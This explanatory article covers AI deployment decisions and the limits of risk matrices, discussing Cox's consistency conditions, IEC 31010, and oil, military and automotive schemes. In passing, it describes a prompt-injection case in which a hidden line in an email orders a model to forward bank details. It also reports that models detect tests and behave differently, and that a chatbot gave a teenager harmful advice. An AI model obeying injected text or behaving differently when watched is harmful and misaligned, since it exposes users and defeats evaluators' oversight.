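# Why no single risk matrix fits every AI deployment decision, and how maturity, threat and risk frameworks divide the work

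## What has to be decided before an AI system is put into use?

An AI deployment decision is the choice to put an AI system into use, restrict it, delay it or refuse it. A hospital makes one when it lets a language model write discharge letters, and a bank makes one when it switches on a fraud detector. The company that trained a model also makes one when it gives its own engineers access months before customers get it. Each time, somebody has to judge what could go wrong and whether to go ahead anyway. A common tool for this is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level, such as "medium" or "high", to each combination of likelihood and severity categories.

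A deployment decision involves at least five different kinds of question. A risk matrix mainly helps answer one of them, and no published matrix covers all five for every system. Specialists built other tools for other parts of the decision. Maturity frameworks grade how well established an organisation's practices are, threat frameworks help identify who could attack a system and how, and risk frameworks are processes for identifying, analysing, judging and treating possible harms.

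| Question | What someone has to judge | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the organisation able to run the system? | The organisation: its people, procedures and habits | A grade, or a list of gaps |
| Who could attack or misuse it, and how? | The options open to an attacker or a careless user | A list of routes |
| What harm could follow, how likely and how severe? | The system in its context of use | An estimate for each harm, in words or numbers |
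| Does the law permit this use, and on what terms? | The legal category of the use | Yes, no, or yes with duties attached |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable given the benefit, and who may accept it? | The trade-off | A decision with somebody's name under it |

"Context of use" means a system's task, users, data, permissions and surroundings. It is the most important phrase in the table because the same software can be used in very different surroundings.

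### The basic terms

A small letting agency might connect a language model to its inbox to answer tenants' emails. One *risk* is that the model sends one tenant's rent statement to another. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which also includes unexpected benefits (ISO vocabulary, reproduced in full in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Risk Management*, 2022). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards use the narrower sense. Most of the argument over deployment is also about harm.

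*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening. ISO accepts a number or plain words, so the agency may write "one misdirected statement in 5,000 emails" or "unlikely". *Severity* is how bad the outcome would be, which can vary even when the model makes the same mistake. A misdirected statement that shows £40 of arrears embarrasses someone, but a misdirected letter that gives the new address of a tenant who has fled a violent partner could get her killed.

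The next two terms come from security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or disclosure. For the letting agency, that could be a fraudster who sends an email with a hidden line of text ordering the model to forward a landlord's bank details. The glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Here, the weakness is that the model may obey an instruction in an incoming email as if the agency had written it. The agency can't prevent fraudsters from existing, which fits ISO's remark that one has relatively little control over a threat. It has more control over the weakness and over how much the model may do on its own.

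A *control* is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. For example, the agency might have a clerk read every draft before it goes out. ISO cautions that controls do not always have the intended effect, and a tired clerk may approve a bad draft. The chance of that happening is part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once controls are in place. ISO notes that residual risk can also include risks nobody has identified, so any figure for it covers only the known part. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk that an organisation or a law is prepared to accept. The agency may tolerate an occasional wrong viewing time but not a single leak of bank account details.

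### How the questions differ

Readiness is a property of the organisation. In its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the UK government expects a public-sector AI project to involve an AI governance officer, senior leaders, data teams, engineers, security staff, lawyers, experts in the field where the system will work, and end users. One person may hold several of these roles. The letting agency has perhaps four employees, so a useful assessment would check whether any of them would notice that the model had begun to make mistakes and could switch it off. The toolkit's guidance also describes a clear response plan as an option that teams often overlook. Much of an organisation's readiness carries over from one system to the next, so a good readiness grade does little to distinguish a harmless system from a dangerous one.

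Assessing attack and misuse requires a different kind of thinking, because the assessor has to consider the system from someone else's position. That person may not be hostile. EU lawmakers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside a system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A tenant who asks the agency's model whether he can legally withhold rent isn't attacking anyone, but he may act on a bad answer.

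In cybersecurity, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, "threat modelling" means identifying the threats to a system and how they would affect the people with a stake in it. Among people who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the same phrase sometimes means identifying the threats that the AI system poses to society. Two teams can therefore both report that they have finished their threat modelling when one has studied threats to the system and the other has studied threats from it. In either sense, the result is mainly a list of threats. Its length depends partly on how hard somebody looked, and it does not by itself show how often a given threat will occur or how much harm it will do.

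Deciding whether to put an AI system into use requires an estimate of the harm it could cause, through accidents as well as attacks. The estimate may be rough, but it applies to the system in its context of use. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low. It also notes that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real operation. An honest estimate is therefore sometimes a wide range, or an admission that nobody knows yet.

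The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI by category, with four tiers that range from prohibited uses to minimal-risk ones that it leaves largely unregulated, as summarised in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*. A prohibited use stays prohibited even if its estimated harm is low, and many lawful systems are still a bad choice for the organisation considering buying them. Finding the right category can be hard. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published three sets of draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. The set on standalone systems runs to 148 pages, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

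To accept a risk, somebody has to weigh the risk that remains against the system's benefits. ISO calls acceptance an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and defines a "risk owner" as a person or body with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. Under the UK toolkit, senior leaders set the level of risk they are willing to take, and ideally the departmental board signs it off. According to the guidance, defining that level is the most challenging part of the exercise.

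In some industries, companies do not set their own risk tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents. NIST sets no such figure for AI and leaves tolerance to organisations, sectors and lawmakers, because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application. That position is defensible, but it can let an organisation decide how much risk other people bear, since NIST itself observes that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected people. The letting agency, for example, decides how many of its tenants' letters can be misdirected.

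Keeping risk within accepted limits is not enough to justify deploying a system. Ziosi and colleagues separate the criteria for accepting a risk from the criteria for choosing between courses of action, such as deploying now, waiting, restricting the system or adding more safeguards. A chatbot may be lawful, well defended and competently run, with a residual risk inside every limit, but if it saves nobody any time, there is no reason to accept even a small risk.

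### More outcomes than yes and no

Ziosi and colleagues describe the deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A developer can release a system gradually, to a few users first and more later. It can also require people to apply for access, or offer hosted access, where customers use the model on the developer's servers without holding a copy. A deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority, has similar choices on a smaller scale. The letting agency could allow the model to draft messages but not send them, or to handle viewing times but nothing involving money.

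Release inside the organisation that built the system also belongs on this list, though it is easy to forget because no customer sees it. Under the AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about public releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that developers may largely lack internal rules for such decisions.

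EU law also lets a provider test an AI system temporarily in real-world conditions. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the test meets the legal conditions, it does not count as placing the system on the market. The law also defines two ways to reverse a release. *Withdrawal* stops a system in the supply chain from becoming available, and *recall* gets systems that deployers already have returned, taken out of service or disabled. NIST says that development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" where severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, until people can manage the risk sufficiently. Stopping safely matters when staff have come to depend on the system and their old procedure no longer exists.

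Each of these outcomes changes what was assessed. If the agency takes away the model's permission to send, the context of use is different, the harm estimate is out of date and the clerk's job changes. ISO's vocabulary notes that treating a risk can create new ones. The people responsible then have to assess the risk again. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard practice as reassessing after every round of safeguards and, if the risk is still too high, adding more safeguards or halting or recalling the system. A "high" label in the first round does not show which restriction would reduce the risk.

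### One model, two uses

Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model and considers two uses for it. Ward managers could use it to tidy their notes from staff meetings, or the emergency department could use it to rank arriving patients by urgency, based on what they report. The vendor, the model and its test scores are the same in both cases.

Suppose too that the model drops a word such as "not" once in every 200 texts, a figure invented for this example. In the meeting notes, the manager who reads the draft usually catches the mistake, having been in the room. An emergency department with 200 arrivals a day would get about one such misreading daily. Some would do no damage, but others would leave a man with a heart attack waiting behind someone with a sprained wrist, while the nurse who might have caught the error looks after the patients the model ranked first. The likelihood and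 severity of harm therefore differ between the two uses, even though the error rate is the same.

The other questions also have different answers for the two tools. Hardly anyone has a motive to tamper with meeting notes, but a patient who has waited five hours has a strong motive to learn which phrases move people up the queue. To run the notes tool, the hospital needs someone to manage accounts. For triage, it needs clinicians who check the ranking and a way of working when the system is down. A ward manager could reasonably accept the risk of badly written minutes, but she should not be the one to accept the risk of using the triage tool on behalf of everyone who comes to the hospital.

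The legal answers also differ. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), counts spam filters and customer service chatbots among the vast majority of applications that present no particular risk and face few rules or none. A tool for internal minutes seems to belong in the same group. But the European Commission's draft guidance on Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers emergency triage. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under that list. If the triage tool also qualifies as a medical device, it has duties under both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The Commission's drafts of May 2026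 refer to a revised timeline for the AI Act's high-risk rules, then proposed under the AI Omnibus package of amendments. Management Solutions reports that, on this timeline, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The model still matters. A model that dropped a word once in 20,000 texts would be better at both jobs, and one that can write working attack code can do so wherever someone can prompt it freely. But the developer who measured the error rate did not know about the emergency department. NIST also warns that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries different risks from those the developer saw.

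A tool can also shift from one use to the other without anyone deciding to change it. The hospital approved the notes tool for meetings, but a ward manager who likes it tries it on the handover from the night shift. It does well, her colleagues copy her, and within a month nurses are reading the model's summary of which patients need watching instead of the handover itself, so the tool now affects patient care.

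## How does a risk matrix work, and where does it go wrong?

A risk matrix, the usual tool for assessing harm, takes minutes to learn and fits on one page. But the risk level in each cell depends heavily on choices the designer made before anyone rated any harms, and those choices are easy to forget once the matrix is in use.

### Building a matrix

The main international guidance is IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques that ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Malaysia adopted both the 2009 and 2019 editions unchanged, so their full text appears in Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011* (2011) and Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021), respectively. The letting agency with a language model in its inbox could follow either edition.

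Building a risk matrix starts with choosing the categories for each axis. Scales with three, four or five points are the most common. According to the 2009 edition, the severity scale should run from the worst credible outcome down to the smallest outcome of concern. The agency uses four categories on each axis.

The agency then defines the boundaries between levels with numbers, because people disagree about what "unlikely" means. It uses incidents per year for likelihood and the cost of one incident for severity. According to the 2019 edition, each step generally needs to be ten times the one before it for the scales to match the data.

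The agency then gives each cell a risk level. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| | Minor (£10–£100) | Moderate (£100–£1,000) | Serious (£1,000–£10,000) | Severe (£10,000–£100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10–100 a year) | Medium | High | High | High |
| Occasional (1–10 a year) | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (once in 1–10 years) | Low | Low | Medium | High |
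| Rare (once in 10–100 years) | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

This matrix treats likelihood and severity alike. The sample matrix in the 2009 edition gives severity more weight. It has five risk levels, with I the most serious. The worst outcome at the lowest likelihood is rated II, while the mildest outcome at the highest likelihood is rated only IV. Either design is legitimate, and the choice between them reflects what the organisation is most concerned about.

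Last, the agency attaches a decision rule to each level. A high risk might mean that the feature stays off until a control lowers the level, a medium risk that the owner signs for it and reviews it in three months, and a low risk that someone logs it. The 2009 edition warns that the lowest likelihood on the scale must be acceptable for the worst outcome. Otherwise, every activity that could conceivably end in that outcome is rated intolerable, whatever anyone does about it.

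Using the matrix is harder than building it. Suppose the agency sends 10,000 emails a year and the model misdirects one in 5,000. That makes two a year, which is "occasional", and most of them need only an apology and an hour's work, which is "minor", so the rating is low. But one misdirected email might give a violent man the new address of a tenant who fled from him. The 2009 edition says that it is often appropriate to focus on the most serious credible outcome, and sometimes to rate the common problem and the unlikely catastrophe as separate risks. It also says to use the likelihood of the chosen outcome, not of the event that leads to it. If one misdirected email in 1,000 exposed a tenant in this way, the agency would expect it once in 500 years, which is below the lowest level on its likelihood scale. Its severity scale doesn't cover a resulting death either, because the columns stop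 at £100,000.

### What a consistent matrix has to look like

The best-known critique of matrices is mathematical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked how far the levels in a matrix can agree with the underlying quantity, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. For the letting agency, that product is an expected cost per year. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out Cox's three conditions and sketches the proofs.

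*Weak consistency* requires every risk at the top level to be larger than every risk at the bottom level. The agency's matrix just meets this condition. The largest possible low risk is one incident a year at £1,000, and the smallest possible high risk also comes to £1,000 a year. The condition does not constrain the medium level, which in this matrix covers everything from £100 to £10,000 a year.

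*Betweenness* requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest. The agency's matrix fails this test. A harm that happens 0.99 times a year and costs £990 is low, and one that happens 1.01 times a year and costs £1,010 is high, though the expected cost is only 4 per cent higher. The two cells touch at a corner, with no medium cell between them. The agency could fix this by downgrading the three high cells nearest the medium diagonal, but then seven of its sixteen cells would be medium and the matrix would separate fewer risks.

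*Consistent colouring* is based on the idea that equal risks should get equal levels, but no matrix can fully achieve this. On a graph, points with the same product of likelihood and severity form a downward-sloping curve, which always cuts across the horizontal and vertical edges of cells. In the agency's table, 60 incidents a year at £80 each rate as medium and 2.4 a year at £2,000 each rate as high, though both total £4,800. Cox therefore applies the condition only to the top (red) and bottom (green) levels. A red cell must contain risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green cells.

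Under weak consistency, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. One of the same sloping curves would pass through the middle of that edge, with part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some "low" risks would be larger than some "high" ones. If the scales run down to zero, every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column includes some tiny risks, so none of those cells can be red.

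Cox showed that the three conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and rule out red in the column and row next to them. For a matrix with three colours and three categories on each axis, that leaves only one permissible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A three-colour matrix with four categories on each axis also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

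Even the three-by-three matrix that meets the conditions ranks some risks in the wrong order. If both axes are divided into equal thirds, a 30 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome falls in the bottom row and is rated green, although its probability times severity is 0.3. A 40 per cent chance of an outcome 40 per cent as severe is rated yellow, although its product is only 0.16. The conditions guarantee only that every red risk is larger than every green one.

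### Cox's four criticisms

Cox's first criticism is poor resolution. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A rough calculation on the approved three-by-three matrix shows why. Two hazards at the same level have no ranking, and neighbouring levels overlap, so the matrix can reliably rank only a red hazard against a green one. If hazards fall evenly across the nine cells, that happens in 10 pairs out of 81, or about 12 per cent. Many of the other pairs will also be in the right order, but the matrix doesn't show which. Cox also describes "range compression", where quantitatively very different risks get identical ratings.

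He adds that a matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an older American military safety standard, both arguably count as "frequent". The first leak rates as medium because losing an ounce of fuel is negligible, and the second rates as high because losing ten pounds is marginal or even critical. Yet the small spills add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. The ratings are wrong because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so once a week and 840 times a week count the same, and the severity category covers only one spill at a time.

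The rating depends on how somebody words the entry. Recording the small spills as one continuous leak, which an engineer might consider the only sensible choice, would change it.

The most serious error arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worse harms are rarer. Cox wrote that matrices can then be "worse than useless", leading to decisions worse than random ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his demonstration, which needs only a two-by-two matrix with each axis divided at 0.5. A risk is low if it is below 0.5 on both axes, medium if it is above 0.5 on one, and high if it is above 0.5 on both. In the demonstration, each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75.

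| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

No risk falls in the high cell. In the low cell, both numbers lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product runs from 0.125 to 0.141. In the medium cells, one number is above 0.5, which forces the other below 0.25, and the product is always under 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one. A manager who followed the matrix would choose wrongly whenever two risks had different ratings, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

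Vatanpour and colleagues think that negative correlation between likelihood and severity is common, because societies put most effort into making the worst hazards rare. The reversal also depends on where the risks fall relative to the matrix's boundaries. If likelihood and severity add up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, the correlation is just as strong, but the same matrix correctly puts every high risk above every medium one. The person who fills in a matrix rarely has the figures to check where the risks fall.

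Cox also argues that severity is hard to categorise objectively when the consequences are uncertain, that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk, and that risk levels are a poor guide to spending. If the letting agency could remove a medium risk for £200 but would need £20,000 to reduce a high one, treating high risks first would waste its money.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

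Cox's examples are mostly constructed, so they leave open whether people make these mistakes in practice. To find out, three petroleum engineering researchers, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, searched OnePetro, a database of oil and gas papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*. According to a summary in JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, they found 527 papers and dropped the 120 published before 2000. Of the remaining 407, they kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. After removing papers that repeated the same example, they had 30.

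All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. They also used terms inconsistently. One paper used "frequent" for more than one occurrence a year, and another used it for more than one in ten years. In six papers with enough detail to check, 83 per cent of the likelihood scores fell between the ends of the scale, which makes different risks even harder to tell apart.

Thomas and colleagues also found problems they believed were new. They used a published drilling example with three possible outcomes: severe losses of drilling fluid (a 40 per cent chance, costing $1–5 million), trouble controlling the well (10 per cent, $5–20 million) and a blowout (5 per cent, over $20 million). Many companies number the categories of likelihood and consequence and multiply the two numbers, though arithmetic on ranks has no sound basis. Some companies count upwards, so that 6 is the worst, and others count downwards,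 so that 1 is the worst. Downward scales appeared in five of the 30 papers and upward scales in the rest.

| Outcome | Score counting up (highest is worst) | Score counting down (lowest is worst) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 5 × 4 = 20, first | 2 × 3 = 6, second | $1.2 million |
| Well control | 3 × 5 = 15, second | 4 × 2 = 8, third | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 2 × 6 = 12, third | 5 × 1 = 5, first | $2.5 million |

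The more popular numbering ranks the blowout last, and reversing it ranks the blowout first, even though the estimates are the same. The final column multiplies each outcome's probability by the typical cost that Thomas and colleagues assign to it elsewhere in their paper ($50 million for the blowout). On those figures, the blowout's expected loss is about twice that of either alternative.

The boundaries between categories had a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues made each likelihood category wider than the one before by a fixed multiple, then varied the multiple. With scores counted upwards, well control ranked first at a multiple of 2.15 and last at 2.20, although an engineer would have no principled reason to choose 2.20 over 2.15. At 2.25, well control ranked second and the blowout ranked last.

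The study sampled only papers that recommend matrices, so it can't show how well a careful sceptic would design one. The flip between counting up and counting down affects only organisations that multiply scores, not those that read a level from a table. The most important limit is that the researchers examined designs, not what happened at the wells. They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they did not measure whether matrices had made any decisions worse.

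They also claim that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and that nobody can overcome them. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, takes a milder view and offers guidance on designing matrices that avoid ranking reversals. Cox's theorem suggests that both are partly right. Careful design can prevent a top-level risk from being smaller than a bottom-level one, but it can't rule out reversals between neighbouring levels. In a matrix like the letting agency's, where every category is ten times the one before, each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected cost and shares a tenfold range with its neighbours.

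### What the international standard concedes

IEC 31010 recommends risk matrices and lists their weaknesses in the same clause. Three of the limitations in the 2009 edition are directly relevant to any attempt to build one matrix for many kinds of decision.

A risk matrix should suit its circumstances, so "it may be difficult to have a common system" even across the circumstances relevant to a single organisation, let alone a whole industry.

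Users also cannot add risks together. Any number of low risks still rates as low, so a system with fifty low ratings looks as safe as a system with one. Splitting a risk can also make it look smaller. The letting agency could divide "misdirected letters" into twenty kinds, by type of letter and recipient, and each kind would be rare enough to move down the scale. The 2009 edition warns that a more detailed analysis produces more scenarios with lower probabilities and so underestimates the actual risk.

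The third limitation is that users find it difficult to combine or compare risk levels for different kinds of consequence, such as financial loss, injury and environmental damage.

The second edition replaced the first (IEC, 2019) but kept all three limitations with small changes of wording. It adds that a valid matrix takes good expertise to design, that a single value for severity misrepresents harms with a range of outcomes, and that very low likelihoods are hard to imagine. It also notes that different people often give the same risk very different ratings, which leaves the tool "open to manipulation". The 2019 edition lists the matrix among techniques for recording and reporting, although it still allows people to use one when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. A note explains that the example scales have blank rows so that nobody can copy them directly, because organisations should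 always customise the scales.

The 2019 edition adds a matrix's ability to compare risks with different types of consequence to its list of strengths, yet a few lines later it repeats that such comparisons are difficult. Its sample severity scale shows how both can be true. The top rating covers the maximum credible financial loss, "multiple fatalities" and irreversible environmental harm, so anyone can compare an oil spill with a fatal accident by looking up their ratings. Whoever drew up the scale had already made the difficult judgement that these consequences belong in the same row.

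### Screening, discussion and a test on real infections

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these criticisms but argue that the critics have the wrong use in mind. Both editions of IEC 31010 describe the matrix as a common screening tool for choosing which of many identified risks need closer analysis or a more senior manager's attention. It also suits cases where data are scarce or the stakes don't justify a longer study. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values matrices for keeping a workshop on track and for provoking discussion, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating.

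According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when Bratvold presented the oil industry findings, people in the audience also told him that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. He answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". He is a little softer in a footnote to his own paper, where he allows that matrices may be better than doing nothing, since anything that gets people to discuss the risks will help.

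A risk matrix is reasonable for screening as long as someone occasionally rechecks the risks it rates low. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions won't rate a bottom-level risk above a top-level one, and a rough first sort doesn't need much more than that. The fuel leaks show that screening can miss small harms that happen constantly. A letting agency whose model gets the rent slightly wrong in every tenth email could easily rate that error as low risk.

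Vatanpour and colleagues ran the most direct test of Cox's worst case. They wanted real hazards whose frequency and severity were negatively correlated, so they chose infections that patients can catch from a blood transfusion. For 12 infections, they took Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996, nearly all from blood donors. The frequencies ranged from under one in a million to nine in ten. They judged severity themselves using criteria from the UK's National Health Service, and gave each severity level a value ten times that of the level below. Then they placed the infections in a matrix with four risk levels and compared those levels with frequency multiplied by severity.

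The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, the condition that Cox said could make a matrix worse than chance. Yet the matrix put the real infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection rated low had more than 3. There was range compression, since risks within the low level differed by up to a thousandfold.

The researchers had to invent data to produce a reversal. They fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four extra points in a gap in the data. Two of these points fell in the medium level, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real infection with an estimated risk of 10 on the same curve, remained in the low level.

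This is only weak evidence in favour of matrices. None of the 12 infections reached the top two levels, so the test did not show how well the matrix works where mistakes do the most harm. The severity figures are the researchers' own judgements, so the "true" risks are partly a matter of opinion. HIV rates as low on this matrix because infected donations had become so rare. The researchers think the lack of high risks most likely reflects years of effort to make transfusions safer, so a low rating does not mean that the effort can stop. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep using matrices, but they insist that a matrix should be only one input to a decision.

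### Fields that share one matrix

Some industries do use a standard matrix. The American military has one for system safety, the discipline of preventing accidents with equipment. Slides published by NDIA, the National Defense Industrial Association, reproduce the version in the current standard, MIL-STD-882E:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
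| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth row, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

This matrix works across aircraft, ships and software because the military standardises so much else. Severity covers death or injury, environmental damage and financial loss, as AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management* explains, and the standard defines the categories. Programmes must use those definitions and that matrix unless they get formal approval for a tailored version, according to a paragraph of the standard quoted in U.S. Air Force (2014) slides. Numerical probabilities are optional. Policy also fixes who may accept a risk. According to another set of NDIA slides, the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, a programme executive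 officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. They must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

Cox would put the whole bottom row at the lowest level, but the defence matrix rates an improbable catastrophe as medium. Some ranking errors between "medium" and "low" are therefore likely, but they don't change who signs because the programme manager accepts both. The boundaries can also change. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* lists higher dollar values in the severity descriptions among its changes.

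Krisper describes a scheme with three scales instead of two, which carmakers share under the safety standard ISO 26262. An engineer imagines a hazardous situation on the road and rates how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often drivers find themselves in that situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for them to control (C1 to C3). Adding the three ranks gives an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, or a lower grade called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard with the worst rank on every scale gets a D, and each higher level brings much stricter requirements for developing the part. The scheme assumes a driver, a vehicle, a road and bodily injury as the harm, so engineers at different companies who disagree about a rating are at least discussing the same kind of risk.

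Engineers still argue over the ranks. E2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and E3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper asks where six times a year belongs. Engineers may also rate exposure either by how often a situation arises or by how much driving time it takes up, and switching from one to the other can change the rank completely. Moving a borderline case from D to C can halve the development effort, so a company has a strong reason to argue for C.

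The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says that one matrix can cover injury, environmental damage, financial loss and reputation together if all four have a common measure, such as money. It doesn't say that one matrix will work where they don't. The American standard doesn't state this condition, but meets it by stipulating how different kinds of harm compare.

A risk matrix designed for one industry, or even one company, may not suit every operation within it. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on two methods for analysing hazards in chemical plants, describes problems with matrices that companies had issued for all their sites. Some did not suit the operation under review. Others were so cautious about severe but unlikely accidents that they led to demands for extra safeguards the plant may not have needed.

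## What makes a common scale harder to build for AI?

Carmakers can share one scheme because they agree on what an accident looks like, who gets hurt and how to compare injuries. People who deploy AI agree much less on these points. Some of the obstacles below affect the likelihood axis of a risk matrix, while others affect the severity axis or the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

### Few failures on record

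People usually estimate likelihood from past experience. A fire insurer has decades of fire records, but the public databases of AI incidents are young and depend largely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such databases may capture the events that got the most attention rather than the most probable or serious ones.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which covers catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some forms of loss of control over AI. They found further gaps in the evidence. Incident records often show that something happened but not what the AI contributed. The portals that track software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Attackers are also building AI into their ordinary work, so it is becoming harder to observe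 how often attacks would succeed without it.

Testing can fill only part of the gap. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. To support a rating of "less than one in 10,000", a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. That condition is getting harder to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

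Where data run out, people rely on judgement, and Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that this is why many AI risk assessments fail. Their paper is a proposal based on earlier research and includes no experiment. They cite evidence that people underestimate risks, cling to their first estimate and give too much weight to memorable incidents. Teams also have a reason to keep ratings low, because a high rating can delay a launch or require spending on controls.

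Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the broad questions with 64 observable factors in seven categories. To rate how likely a biased decision is, an assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how diverse the affected population is. Ratings start at 1 on a five-point scale, and each relevant factor adds a point. If a system has many users and its data is both very sensitive and very valuable, its impact rating is at least 4. Assessors may adjust the result.

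The questions are useful because a manager can check the answers, but the scoring is weaker. Four relevant factors already bring the rating to 5, so a fifth doesn't change it. The suggested risk score is likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5), with each rated from 1 to 5. A control rated 5 reduces the score to zero, as if no residual risk remained, and even a control rated 1, the lowest rating, reduces it by a fifth.

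Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organisations. Their examples of failure don't show whether subjective scoring was to blame. The property company Zillow lost $304 million when its pricing algorithm overvalued homes, but the paper doesn't examine Zillow's risk assessment.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Someone has to describe a harm before anyone can rate it. The letting agency can probably list most of what its email model will do, but the model's developer can't, because the same model may also write discharge letters, computer code and school essays. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also find that many frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and are less systematic about how customers connect and use it.

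When a risk assessment leaves out a possible use of an AI system, any harm from that use gets neither a likelihood nor a severity rating, and the omission can only make the system look safer. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current risk estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a developer choose which known danger to tackle first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

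Some harms also build up over many uses. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His conversations with ChatGPT over several months contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide by the model, spread across many separate chats. A test that scores one short conversation at a time could miss this pattern, and a severity category chosen for a single bad answer would miss it too.

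Restricting a system to a few known uses makes this obstacle much smaller, but only if the restriction holds in practice. The hospital's notes tool gradually came to be used in patient care without anyone deciding that it should be.

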